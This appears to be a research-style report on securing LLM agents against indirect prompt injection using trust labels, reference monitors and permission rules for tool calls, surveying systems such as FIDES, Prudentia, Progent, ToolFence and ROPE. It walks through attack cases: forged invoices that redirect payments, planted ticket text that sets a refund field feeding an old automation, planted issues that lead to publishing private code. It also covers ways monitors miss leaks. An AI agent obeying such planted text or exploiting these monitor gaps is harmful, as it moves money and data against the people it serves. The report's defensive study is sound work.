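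Explicit secrecy covers only what a fixed sequence of calls, *g*, reveals, but the choice of sequence can also depend on a secret. Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales forecast and then sends a customer one of two public brochures, depending on the forecast. Neither brochure contains anything private, so the permitted-flow policy allows the agent to send either one. A customer who knows how the agent chooses can still work out whether the forecast was good.

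*Non-interference* is a stronger property that rules this out. It requires that secrets have no effect on anything public, including the choice of actions. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents because, in their loop, an agent that had read anything secret could essentially no longer use a tool with public effects. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, also enforce only explicit secrecy.

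Garby and colleagues show that the stronger property can be achieved in a different design. They created a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and gave a machine-checked proof that every program in it, including those the model writes during the run, satisfies a form of non-interference. The main exception is that a program may reveal something by failing to finish. A programmer can have the model read sensitive material in a temporary copy of the conversation, which the software then discards, so the main conversation keeps its less restrictive label. If a task needs an exception, the programmer must write it into the program as an explicit endorsement. The proof also shows that relaxing an integrity label this way leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

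A label tracker can easily miss a leak. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, and the program doesn't change it, the variable keeps its public label even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. The multi-agent version of CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* has the same problem.

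Programs can also leak information without sending the data itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) discusses *side channels* such as timing, errors and the number of times a loop runs. If a program makes one harmless web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone with the server's access log can count the requests. The paper suggests capping such loops, asking for approval before any call inside them that changes something, or combining the requests into one. Costa and colleagues' model doesn't cover timing or the size of network packets.

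How much these omissions matter depends on the size of the secret. Explicit secrecy blocks an agent from leaking a customer database directly, and leaking it through the agent's choice of actions would take an enormous number of actions. But whether a company is about to be sold is a single bit, which one action could reveal.

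## Why is separation hard in workflows that already exist?

FIDES's guarantees hold only if every label is correct. A team that designs an agent and its data together can record each value's source as it arrives. Most companies instead connect agents to databases, permissions and automations set up years earlier, when people read the incoming text and decided what to do.

### A ticket with several authors

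A single support ticket can contain text from a customer, an employee, an agent and the ticketing software itself.

| Part of the ticket | Who could have written it | Sensible label |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket number and time received | The ticketing software | Trusted |
| Sender's address | The sender, who may have forged it | Trusted only if the mail server has authenticated it |
| Subject and message | The customer | Untrusted |
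| Staff note | An employee, perhaps quoting the customer | Untrusted, unless the software can separate out the quotation |
| Summary | An agent that read the message | Untrusted |
| Status | An employee, an agent or an automation | Depends on who set it last, and after reading what |

A ticketing system may log who last edited a ticket, but it rarely records who wrote each sentence of a note.

Every scheme for separating the planes starts from labels like these. The software checks them before each tool call, but no later step can correct a wrong label. Suppose an employee copies two sentences from a customer's email into a note, and the software labels all staff notes as trusted. The agent then gives the customer's sentences the employee's authority. Narisetty and colleagues call provenance assignment the trusted computing base of the whole approach, meaning that every other guarantee depends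 on it. They found it under-specified in every system they surveyed, and they expect deployments to fail there.

Research prototypes offer limited guidance on how to assign the labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews eight papers on labelling. Only four attach labels to data or input sources, while two label tools and two label agents. A label on a tool can't distinguish between parts of a single record that the tool returns.

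*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) treats an email program's tools for reading contacts and drafts as trusted, because the program manages that data itself, and the tools for reading emails and attachments as untrusted. But a draft reply usually quotes the message it answers, so a "trusted" draft can contain a stranger's text.

Labelling each field separately is more precise, but someone has to assign the labels. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that if every field inherits its record's label, field-level tracking is no better than one label per record. In the ticket, even the ticket number would be labelled untrusted or, worse, the customer's message would be labelled trusted because it came from an internal database.

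Some systems make separation easier. Kolluri and colleagues tested their agent, Prudentia, on simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab. They marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted. This worked because the pages already kept users' content apart from the interface, whereas a staff note has no such boundary inside it.

### When a trusted user pastes untrusted text

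The user's own message is the only source that almost every design treats as trusted. Suppose a support employee pastes a customer's email into the chat box and asks the agent to deal with it. The software labels the whole message as trusted, so it shows all of it to the planning model. If the email contains an instruction to change the customer's account, the resulting tool call passes the trusted-action policy. The permitted-flow policy could still stop the agent from sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but it would not stop the change to the account.

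An application can reduce this risk by providing a separate box for material the agent should work on. It could also automatically label pasted text as untrusted, since web applications can detect pasting. Employees would sometimes paste their own notes, and the agent would then ask for an unnecessary approval, but that is much less harmful than trusting text it shouldn't.

The same default makes sense for stored records. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes that a database mark everything users and agents write as unsanitized. The database would keep unsanitized rows out of the agent's prompt and change the mark only after a check, such as a person's review or a search for suspicious patterns.

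The mark covers a whole row, so the customer's message would make the entire ticket unavailable to the agent that has to read it. A search for patterns can also miss an attack, as other detectors do. It is probably better to keep the text, label it as untrusted and hide it in a variable, as FIDES does. *Causality Laundering* adds that whatever upgrades a value to trusted must sit outside the model and resist manipulation.

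Companies can start before they have labelled everything. *APPA* (2026) describes *gradual* labelling, which lets data from unannotated tools pass through intermediate steps without blocking the agent too early. A company could then begin by labelling the tools that send messages or move money. If nobody can identify who wrote an old record, the safe choice is to label all its free text as untrusted.

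### An invoice that carries its own payment details

Correct labels create a different problem when the company wants outside text to determine an action. For example, an accounts clerk asks an agent to pay an invoice and expects it to use the amount and bank account on the invoice. But the recipient of a payment belongs to the control plane, so a strict policy forbids the agent from taking the bank account from the invoice.

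The strict policy addresses a real risk. *A2AS* (2025) describes a scenario in which hidden text in a legitimate-looking invoice causes an assistant to replace the supplier's account number with an attacker's. Employees who handle many invoices can't check the details of each one. The attacker may not need a hidden instruction, because a fake invoice can state the attacker's account number, and a detector that looks for instructions would find nothing in it.

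Format checks don't help much either. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a retail bank's payment agent that can read the recipient, account number and amount from a photograph of a bill. Its software checks, among other things, that the amount isn't zero and that the bank exists. An attacker with a real bank account would pass those checks.

Costa and colleagues give a formal account of how much a task depends on what the agent reads. Let *D* be the set of states the company's data could be in when the task begins, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is in state *d*. The task is *data-independent* if at least one sequence works in every state:

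⋂_{*d* ∈ *D*} *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

A task is *data-dependent* if its steps depend on what the agent reads while doing it, so no plan written in advance can be right in every case. Completing whatever tasks are due in a to-do app is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the tasks to know what to do. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the agent can pass them on as variables whatever they contain.

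Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agent security, by hand.

| Type of task | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, but a quarantined model must process some text | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

In the benchmark, data-dependent tasks are rare in office work and travel but make up more than two fifths of banking and Slack tasks. Those shares amount to only seven banking tasks and nine Slack tasks, which the benchmark's designers chose, so they are weak evidence about the mix of work in a real bank.

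These shares also leave out part of the invoice problem. The agent can pay any invoice with the same three steps: read the file, have a quarantined model extract the details, and make the payment. The task can therefore count as data-independent even though a stranger supplied the account number. A policy that checks only which tool the agent calls would allow the payment.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies requests by how much they leave to outside text. A *fully specified* request names the action and all its details. A *param-open* request names the action but leaves some details to outside text, as in "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt". An *action-open* request leaves the action itself to outside text, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

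Attacks succeeded more often when the user left more open. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a standard attack succeeded on 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two classes. Three system-level defences kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every class, partly by limiting the agent to read-only tools when the request was open-ended. This restriction presumably also stopped the agent from completing many of the tasks on the list. Costa and colleagues saw this problem with FIDES, where many banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file blocked the payment the user wanted.

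### Looking up the account instead of reading it

The best answer for invoices is to take the account number from a record that outsiders can't change. If the accounts department keeps a list of verified suppliers, a payment could work like this:

1. A quarantined model extracts the supplier's name, the purchase order number and the amount from the invoice.
2. Ordinary code finds the supplier on the verified list and takes the account number from there.
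3. The code compares the amount with the purchase order.
4. If the account number on the invoice differs from the one on the list, the code holds the payment, and an employee contacts the supplier using the details already on file.

Like a packet's address in a router, the invoice now selects a row in a list but can't add or change one.

Sequeira and colleagues built a more general version of this check. When a tool call is in doubt, their system allows it if the sensitive values are already on a list and came from a trusted source. Otherwise, it sends the call to a language model, which compares the action with the user's request and may read a limited excerpt of untrusted text. For a payment to an unknown account, holding the money until a person has checked seems safer than relying on that model.

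A supplier list doesn't prevent every loss. An attacker could still get the company to pay a genuine supplier for work the supplier never did, if the amount matched an open order. The list also becomes a target, because anyone who can edit it can redirect future payments. If an agent can update supplier records after reading an email about a change of bank, the stored account number is no more trustworthy than the one on the invoice, so that agent should not have permission to edit the list. New suppliers aren't on the list yet, so an employee has to verify each of them once.

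Many tasks have no such record. A manager who tells an agent to handle the requests in a Slack channel wants the agent's actions to depend on what the messages contain. A developer can limit the agent to a short list of actions, but somebody still has to decide which messages justify which action. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure, and they consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

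### Borrowed authority

Even a well-chosen plan runs with whatever permissions the company has given the agent. RK (2026) writes in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* that developers often use broad API keys and service accounts because they are the fastest way to get a demo working. The agent then goes into production with the same permissions. RK blames this partly on how companies divide the work. AI security questions tend to go to machine-learning teams, while the engineers who know how to restrict credentials often get involved only once the agent is live.

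RK's article is an opinion piece and gives no figures on how common the practice is, but the overly broad default role in Amazon's AgentCore is one concrete case.

Broad permissions are dangerous because someone without authority can trick a program that has it into using it on their behalf. This is called the *confused deputy* problem, a name that comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, cited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original case. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, and it also let users choose a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file in that directory. The compiler overwrote the billing data because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

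*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an office example. An employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, answers. The remedy is to run each request with the permissions of the person who made it.

That remedy fails against indirect prompt injection. When a stranger's email steers the agent, the request appears to come from the employee whose mailbox the agent is reading, and who often has the necessary permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user allows an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it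 can verify who is calling but cannot tell that an email caused the call.

A company can limit the damage by issuing a separate, narrower credential for each task. The agent that summarises invoices would get a read-only credential, which the payment service would reject. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that software be able to cryptographically trace the authority for every step back to the person who granted it.

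Narrow credentials alone can't prevent every leak, as *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves. If a monitor ignores the content and quantity of data, it can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. For example, a support agent must be able to reply to customers, so its credential can't stop it from putting another customer's details in a reply. Preventing this requires checking the content, for example with a confidentiality label.

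### A field that starts a payment

An agent without payment credentials may still cause a payment, because companies have spent years writing automations that act when a field changes. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes an accounts-payable system with separate agents that capture invoices, validate them, propose payments and execute them. In a system like this, an early agent's output can determine what a later agent pays.

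A simpler chain could exist in an ordinary support department:

1. A customer's ticket contains planted text. The support agent, which can edit tickets but can't make payments, sets the field `refund_status` to "approved".
2. An old rule picks up every approved refund and creates a payment request.
3. A nightly job pays all requests below a certain amount, using the finance system's own credentials.

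Every program here stays within its permissions. A review of the agent's tools would show that it can edit tickets but would find nothing about money. Whether an edit is consequential depends on what other software does with the edited field, which the agent's developer may not know.

The chain also drops the label that records where the data came from. The database stores only the word "approved", and the old rule treats it as the company's decision, although it came from an agent that had just read a stranger's message. When the nightly job acts on that value, it becomes a confused deputy as well.

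*Kairos* (2026) addresses this by combining the labels of everything the agent has read and applying them to any location it then writes to, so the refund status would be labeled untrusted. Later software could refuse to act on it. But an automation from 2015 doesn't check labels, so somebody has to modify it or put a check in front of it.

Summers and colleagues put the check in the database, where it applies to every program that uses the data. Their prototype, FlowGuard, rewrites each query to enforce rules that an administrator has set. One rule lets a user account's status change only from "Created" to "Verified", and the researchers suggest similar rules for support tickets, purchase orders and invoices. A company could require a refund to pass through "reviewed" before "approved". The rule would also have to restrict who can make each change, or the agent could make both changes itself.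 FlowGuard is an early system that handles only simple updates.

An easier first step is for the company to list the fields that trigger automations and remove the agent's permission to write to them. If the agent's suggestions are still useful, it can write them to a new field, such as `suggested_refund_status`, that no automation reads. An employee then decides whether to copy each suggestion into the original field, which restores the human decision that the old rule depended on.

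### How people handle approvals

Several of these answers end with a question to an employee, and agent vendors use the same fallback. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. It also notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both see a core vulnerability in *approval fatigue*, where people get used to the prompts and start to approve them without looking. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry.

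People also make mistakes when they do review an agent's actions. In the preregistered study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions through permission prompts approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%). Participants who had written their own permission policies approved 133 of 199 (67%), but they saw only the actions that their policies had referred to them, so the comparison doesn't prove that writing policies makes people less careful.

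Other users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Another category, with 31 reports, involved prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

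*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, an employee who sees a request to set `refund_status` to "approved" learns nothing about the nightly payment job. *GreyZone* (2026) reports a test in which a note on an invoice led a banking assistant to select Alice as the payee instead of the real vendor. The assistant then asked the user to confirm the payment, as its developer had instructed. A user who hadn't opened the invoice would have had to notice the wrong name without help.

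### Planning to ask less often

If people judge approval prompts badly when there are too many, one remedy is to ask less often, which is what Kolluri and colleagues designed Prudentia to do. Earlier agents that use labels, including FIDES, plan without access to the policies, so a rule has no effect on the plan until it blocks a call. Prudentia gives its planning model the policy for each tool and the label of the model's own context, so the model can look for a route that needs no approval or ask the user for a single endorsement.

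They measured how many approvals an agent needs in total over the AgentDojo tasks it completes. They also measured TCR@*k*, the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without any approvals. They compared Prudentia with FIDES and two simpler agents. The basic agent asks before every consequential action, as some commercial coding assistants do. The other adds labels and asks only when a call fails a policy check. The results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

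| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

The basic agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven. Labels alone reduced approvals per completed task by a fifth, so most of the improvement came from hiding text and planning with the rules in mind.

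The gain depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks on its own than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%) and needed more approvals. Planning also adds to the cost. A banking task on GPT-4o cost about 3.9 cents with Prudentia and 0.4 cents with the basic agent with labels, although Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

On the simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack on it succeeded, while 15% to 61% of attacks on the basic agent succeeded, depending on the model and site. But the users' tasks were only to comment on a post or upvote it, which the agent could do without reading what anyone had written, so we can infer little from these results about work with invoices or tickets.

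Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval in runs without attacks, and assumed that a person would approve them, but nobody reviewed any calls in the experiments. They also assumed that a person would stop any malicious call, which is hard to reconcile with participants who approved 40% of overreaching actions. Fewer requests give people fewer chances to make a mistake and may leave them more attention for each request, but this study can't show whether they would judge the remaining ones better.

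The prompt's content therefore matters as much as its frequency. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, because the software around the model produces these and an attacker can't rewrite them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. For the invoice, a useful prompt would show the account number on file next to the one on the invoice, show which email the invoice came from, and warn that the bank may not be able to recover the money.

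## How can separation be added around existing agents and tools?

CaMeL and Prudentia need a planner designed for the purpose, which doesn't help a company that bought its agent from someone else. But almost any agent affects other systems through tool calls, and each call consists of a tool name and arguments. Ordinary software can inspect the call before it runs, without changing the model.

### The reference monitor

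Operating systems face a similar problem when an untrusted program tries to open a file. The standard solution is a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) and use the monitor's three requirements as a checklist for agents.

| Requirement | What it means for an agent | Example of a failure |
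|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Every tool call passes through the monitor | The agent has a built-in tool that bypasses it |
| Tamper-proof | Nothing the agent reads or writes can change the monitor or its rules | A planted email leads to a looser rule |
| Small enough to verify | People can check the whole mechanism | A language model makes the decision |

A monitor also needs a good policy. The usual guide is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the powers it needs for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among the design principles they set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. For example, an agent that pays suppliers on Fridays doesn't need the power to make payments while it summarises Monday's email. Another of their principles, *fail-safe defaults*, is described in *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* as basing access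 on "permission rather than exclusion". Under this principle, an agent should not be able to use a tool unless the policy allows it.

### Rules for a payment tool

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply least privilege through rules on tool names and arguments. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay two suppliers up to 5,000 each. A suitable rule, written here in Progent's notation as an illustration, would be:

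```
allow send_money
when { recipient in ["ACCT-0417", "ACCT-0962"], amount ≤ 5000 },
fallback return "This payment is outside the task"
```

A payment of 1,200 to the first account matches the rule and goes through. Progent blocks a payment of 8,000 to the same account, or any payment to a third account, because it blocks every call that no rule allows. By default, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task. A rule can also stop the agent or ask the user what to do. The check doesn't use a language model, so the wording of a planted email can't change the result.

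A company can also set rules that apply to every task, but it has to choose their form carefully. Progent applies the company's rules first and looks at the task's rules only if no company rule matches. If the company adopted the rule above for all tasks, an agent that was only supposed to summarise email could pay those two suppliers. The rule wouldn't work as a spending limit either, because a payment of 8,000 matches no company rule and a task rule could still allow it. A limit has to be a prohibition:

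```
forbid send_money
when { not (amount ≤ 5000) },
fallback request user inspection
```

Shi and colleagues state that task rules can never permit more than the company's rules do, but their algorithm guarantees this only for calls that a company rule explicitly forbids.

### When a model can widen the rules

Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent reads any outside data. The model then proposes updates as tool results arrive.

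Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes rules that let the agent read mail, look up the user's Slack name and send a Slack message.
3. The agent learns the Slack name, and the model restricts messages to that recipient.
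4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The model may now propose a rule that allows the agent to send email.

The second and fourth steps look alike to Progent, because in both cases a tool result has led the model to ask for more permissions. Progent therefore doesn't try to judge which proposal is legitimate. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow. New rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if

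*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that they permit nothing new. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas hold, can check this because the rules are formal expressions. Any other update needs approval. Replacing one permitted recipient with another counts as widening, even though the number of recipients stays the same.

The updating model is still the design's weak point because it reads text that an attacker may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hostile tool result could lead the model to relax the rules. The solver flags any such update but doesn't decide whether to allow it. Progent can refuse all updates that widen permissions, accept them all, apply a separate setting to each tool, or ask a person. Refusing them all would prevent the agent from ever finishing Alice's tasks, while accepting them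 all would mean an attacker had to fool only the model. A person would see legitimate and planted requests arrive in the same way, although such requests should be infrequent, since only 6% of updates needed approval in Shi and colleagues' tests.

Automatic narrowing can also help an attacker. Suppose that in the second step the user approved Slack messages to anyone, and planted text then caused the model to restrict the recipient to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this update because "anyone" already included the attacker. The rules would then block the intended recipient and allow messages only to the attacker. Progent guarantees that permissions don't grow without approval, but not that the remaining permissions are the right ones. Approving a named recipient is therefore safer than approving a rule that allows anyone.

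Progent limits what the updating model reads. It first asks the model whether a tool call could justify an update, without showing it the call's result. If the model answers no, as it should after the agent sends an email, Progent doesn't pass the result to the updating step.

### Leaving the agent unchanged

Developers can add Progent to their own agents with a few lines of code. For an agent that someone else built, Progent has a *proxy mode*. The user changes two addresses in the agent's settings so its traffic to the language model and its MCP servers passes through Progent. Shi and colleagues used this mode to protect OpenHands, a coding agent, without changing its code.

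The proxy can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. If a coding agent can run shell commands on the user's computer, for example, it can delete files or contact a website without making an MCP call. The proxy then fails the first requirement of a reference monitor. A company can disable the agent's built-in tools, or use the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses the agent can reach. If neither is possible, the company needs an agent whose developers have built the separation into it.

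Prototypes can already insert a check into the path of an existing agent's MCP calls. But the check also needs to know what the user's task permits and which data it can trust, and an existing agent may not provide that information. Deployment onto existing agents may therefore be only partly solved, though Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that develops agent-security tools, consider it already solved, at least in prototype.

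### Adding the task and the origin

The sample payment rule doesn't limit how many times the agent can pay the same supplier or check where the agent found the account number. Two systems from 2026 address these gaps, but they treat different sources as trusted.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) turns the user's request into detailed permissions. Each specifies a tool, the kind of effect it may have, the source of each sensitive argument, the stage of the task and the number of uses. A request to pay a company called BillPay $100 therefore produces permission for one payment. If the agent repeats the call after paying, ToolFence blocks it. If a tool result contains a suggestion to pay someone called Mallory, the model may propose that payment, but the tool result can't create a permission for it.

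An argument can come from the user's request or from a specific field in a specific tool's output. When a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a certain bill, ToolFence can accept the recipient from that bill and reject one from an unrelated message. ToolFence also keeps its own reviewed list of tools and their effects, so a malicious tool description can't grant permissions.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, focus on the origin of each sensitive value. Someone first lists every tool that can change something or send data out, marks its sensitive arguments, and gives each argument a default rule. When a request arrives, a model called the *router* reads the request, this list and some trusted account details. It then chooses which of these origins each argument may have:

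- the user's request, or the user's own identity as the platform records it
- a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as email from Alice's verified address
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as past transactions

Ordinary code then checks that the proposed value appears as a whole value in text from a permitted origin. For example, a trusted message that contains notevil.com doesn't authorise a call to evil.com. For some arguments, the router instead fixes the exact value or, as with the wording of an email, leaves it free.

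The two systems differ most clearly in how they handle bills. Ma and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appears only in the bill. ROPE blocks the payment, even though the user named the website, because it can't verify who wrote the body of the bill and so can't tell a genuine account number from an attacker's. ToolFence's design allows such a payment, which is more convenient but gives no protection if the bill is forged.

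| | Progent | ToolFence | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main addition | Conditions on tools and arguments | Source, stage and number of uses | Verified origin of sensitive values |
| What the model reads when it drafts the rules | The request and the tools | The request and reviewed tool definitions | The request, default rules and account details |
| How permissions can grow during the task | An approver accepts an update | A reviewing model grants a missing permission | They can't, though trusted sources may supply new values |
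| Payee found only in a bill that the user named | Depends on the drafted rule or the approver | Can be allowed | Refused |

ROPE's refusal is probably the better behaviour for a company that keeps a verified supplier list, because the account number is already in a protected record and a genuine payment can still go through. A household may have no such record, and the user then has to check the bill or pay it manually.

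Planted text in a tool result can't influence ROPE's router, because the router never reads tool results, but it can still make mistakes. Ma and colleagues compared several routers on 60 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two default rules, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67. A company can treat the defaults as a minimum and ignore any attempt to loosen them. The agent will then refuse more legitimate work, but the safety of the defaults will no longer depend on the router.

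ToolFence is more flexible but riskier. When the agent needs a permission that wasn't derived from the original request, a separate model decides whether to grant it. That model reviews a proposal from an agent that may already have read hostile text. Li and colleagues report that an attacker can spread instructions over several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the model may then grant too much.

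ROPE depends on accurate information about where each value came from. The platform has to authenticate senders, keep outsiders' text out of protected fields, and pass the origin information to the software that checks the call. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms provide this information unevenly.

### Labels in MCP messages

In 2026, Microsoft built prototypes that pass integrity and confidentiality labels between agents and tools. The prototypes attach the labels to both tool calls and results, using the `_meta` metadata field in MCP messages. Software that doesn't recognise the labels can still use the messages.

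A label can cover a whole message or one part of it. In Microsoft's example, an agent asks to post to a Teams channel. The call as a whole is untrusted, but the text of the post is trusted and only two named people may read it, so the call and its text need separate labels.

Servers can use the same metadata to supply a policy for each tool. The agent's software evaluates the policy before the call, then allows the call, denies it or asks the user. Microsoft's prototype uses Rego, an existing language for access rules, and adds a way for a policy to look up facts. The sample policy for Teams looks up the channel's members. It would deny a post outright only if it couldn't complete its check, for example because the lookup failed.

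This arrangement requires the company to trust the server. A malicious server could label an outsider's text as trusted or supply a policy that allows everything. That risk may be acceptable if the company runs the server itself, but if the server comes from an unfamiliar developer, the company should set the labels and policies.

GitHub's MCP server can supply labels if the client requests them with a setting. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for using them. It keeps a label for the model's entire context, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to the next call. The checks cover only selected tools from GitHub's server, and Microsoft notes that other MCP servers have no support yet. A company that turned the feature on and connected a payment server would have no label checks on payments.

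### The work for each new server

Most MCP servers supply no labels. Microsoft has released an open-source *gateway* that sits between the agent and such servers, adding labels to their results and policies to their tools. Somebody has to configure it for every tool on each server:

1. Define the structure of the tool's results, so that the gateway can tell the fields apart.
2. Write a Python function that works out the labels on the result from the labels on the arguments.
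3. Write a policy for the tool, or choose one of the built-in policies.

For a tool that reads support tickets, a function would first separate the ticket number from the customer's message and the staff notes, then label each part. The policy for a tool that edits tickets would have to account for automations that act on the edited fields. The code may be short, but whoever writes it must know how the company uses its tickets.

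The separation also has to be maintained after the first setup. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, points out that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. It recommends keeping new actions unavailable until the tool's owner has reviewed them. It also recommends testing tools in combination, because a tool that reads sensitive data and a tool that sends messages can together leak the data.

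*Tool annotations* offer a quicker start. These are short descriptions that an MCP server can attach to its tools. Microsoft suggests default policies based on them:

| Annotation | Suggested policy |
|---|---|
| Reads data and doesn't interact with the outside world | Allow |
| Reads data and does interact with the outside world | Allow only if all the arguments are public |
| May be destructive | Ask the user |

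The second policy is needed because even a read can send data out. If a company secretly plans to buy another and its agent searches the web for the other company's name, the search engine receives that name.

Microsoft also suggests inferring labels from annotations, by treating results from the outside world as untrusted and results that require a login as private. This could mislabel the support tickets as trusted, because a developer might reasonably describe an internal ticket database as closed to the outside world even though customers write much of its text. The integrity label has to reflect who wrote the data, which can't be inferred from an annotation that describes what the tool connects to. Since the server's developer supplies the annotations, a careless or dishonest one could also describe a destructive tool as harmless.

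### Private repositories and forgotten labels

GitHub's server relies on a similar assumption. It labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. Restricting access to a repository limits who can write to it, but outsiders' text can still get in. An employee might paste a customer's bug report into an issue, or a developer might copy in code from another project.

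The consequences can be serious because Microsoft's rule for coding agents blocks a public post only when the context is both untrusted and private. Suppose an employee copies a customer's report into a private repository, and the report contains a planted instruction to publish some of the company's code:

1. The agent reads the issue, which the server labels trusted and private.
2. The model follows the instruction and reads the code, which has the same labels.
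3. The agent asks to post the code on a public repository. The context is private but not untrusted, so the rule allows it.

Microsoft's sample policy for Teams has the same weakness. It allows any message from a trusted context, so one wrong integrity label also disables the protection of private data.

OpenAI's guide is more cautious. It describes a coding agent working in a private repository that contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The guide treats the repository's contents as low-trust input and relies on other controls to keep the change out of production. Microsoft's products also differ on this point. Microsoft's sample code for Agent Framework labels every issue as untrusted, even in a private repository, because the developer doesn't control who writes issues.

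GitHub's choice lets an agent work across private repositories without constant approval requests. If every private file were untrusted, the agent's context would be both untrusted and private after the first read, and every public post would need approval. A better compromise might be to trust code that employees have reviewed and merged, but treat issues and comments as untrusted.

Agent Framework's release post describes it as trusting the results of unlabelled tools, but the documentation does not. If the post is right, a developer who forgot to label a tool for reading email would lose much of the protection. The planning model would read the emails directly, because the framework hides only untrusted text, and the integrity check would treat any action the emails prompted as trusted.

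This is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Progent blocks any tool that no rule mentions, so a forgotten rule causes an error that somebody will notice. A forgotten label in Agent Framework can go unnoticed because the agent continues to work. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make the default stricter. The safest default would be untrusted and private, but it would probably cause many unnecessary refusals at first. Alternatively, the framework could refuse to start until a developer had labelled every tool, which would take some initial effort but avoid repeated interruptions later.

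### What vendors provide

Microsoft and GitHub have released code for all of these components, but none is yet a finished enterprise product.

| Component | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Labels for files and issues | Off unless the client requests it |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Label tracking and checks for selected GitHub tools | Experimental, behind a feature flag |
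| Microsoft Agent Framework | Labels, hidden variables and checks before tool calls | In the core package from version 1.3.0, marked experimental |
| Microsoft's MCP gateway | Labels and policies for servers that lack them | Open source, for experimentation |

These parts also don't have a common standard yet. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal for labels and policies. A company that writes its own labelling code now may have to change it once a standard is agreed.

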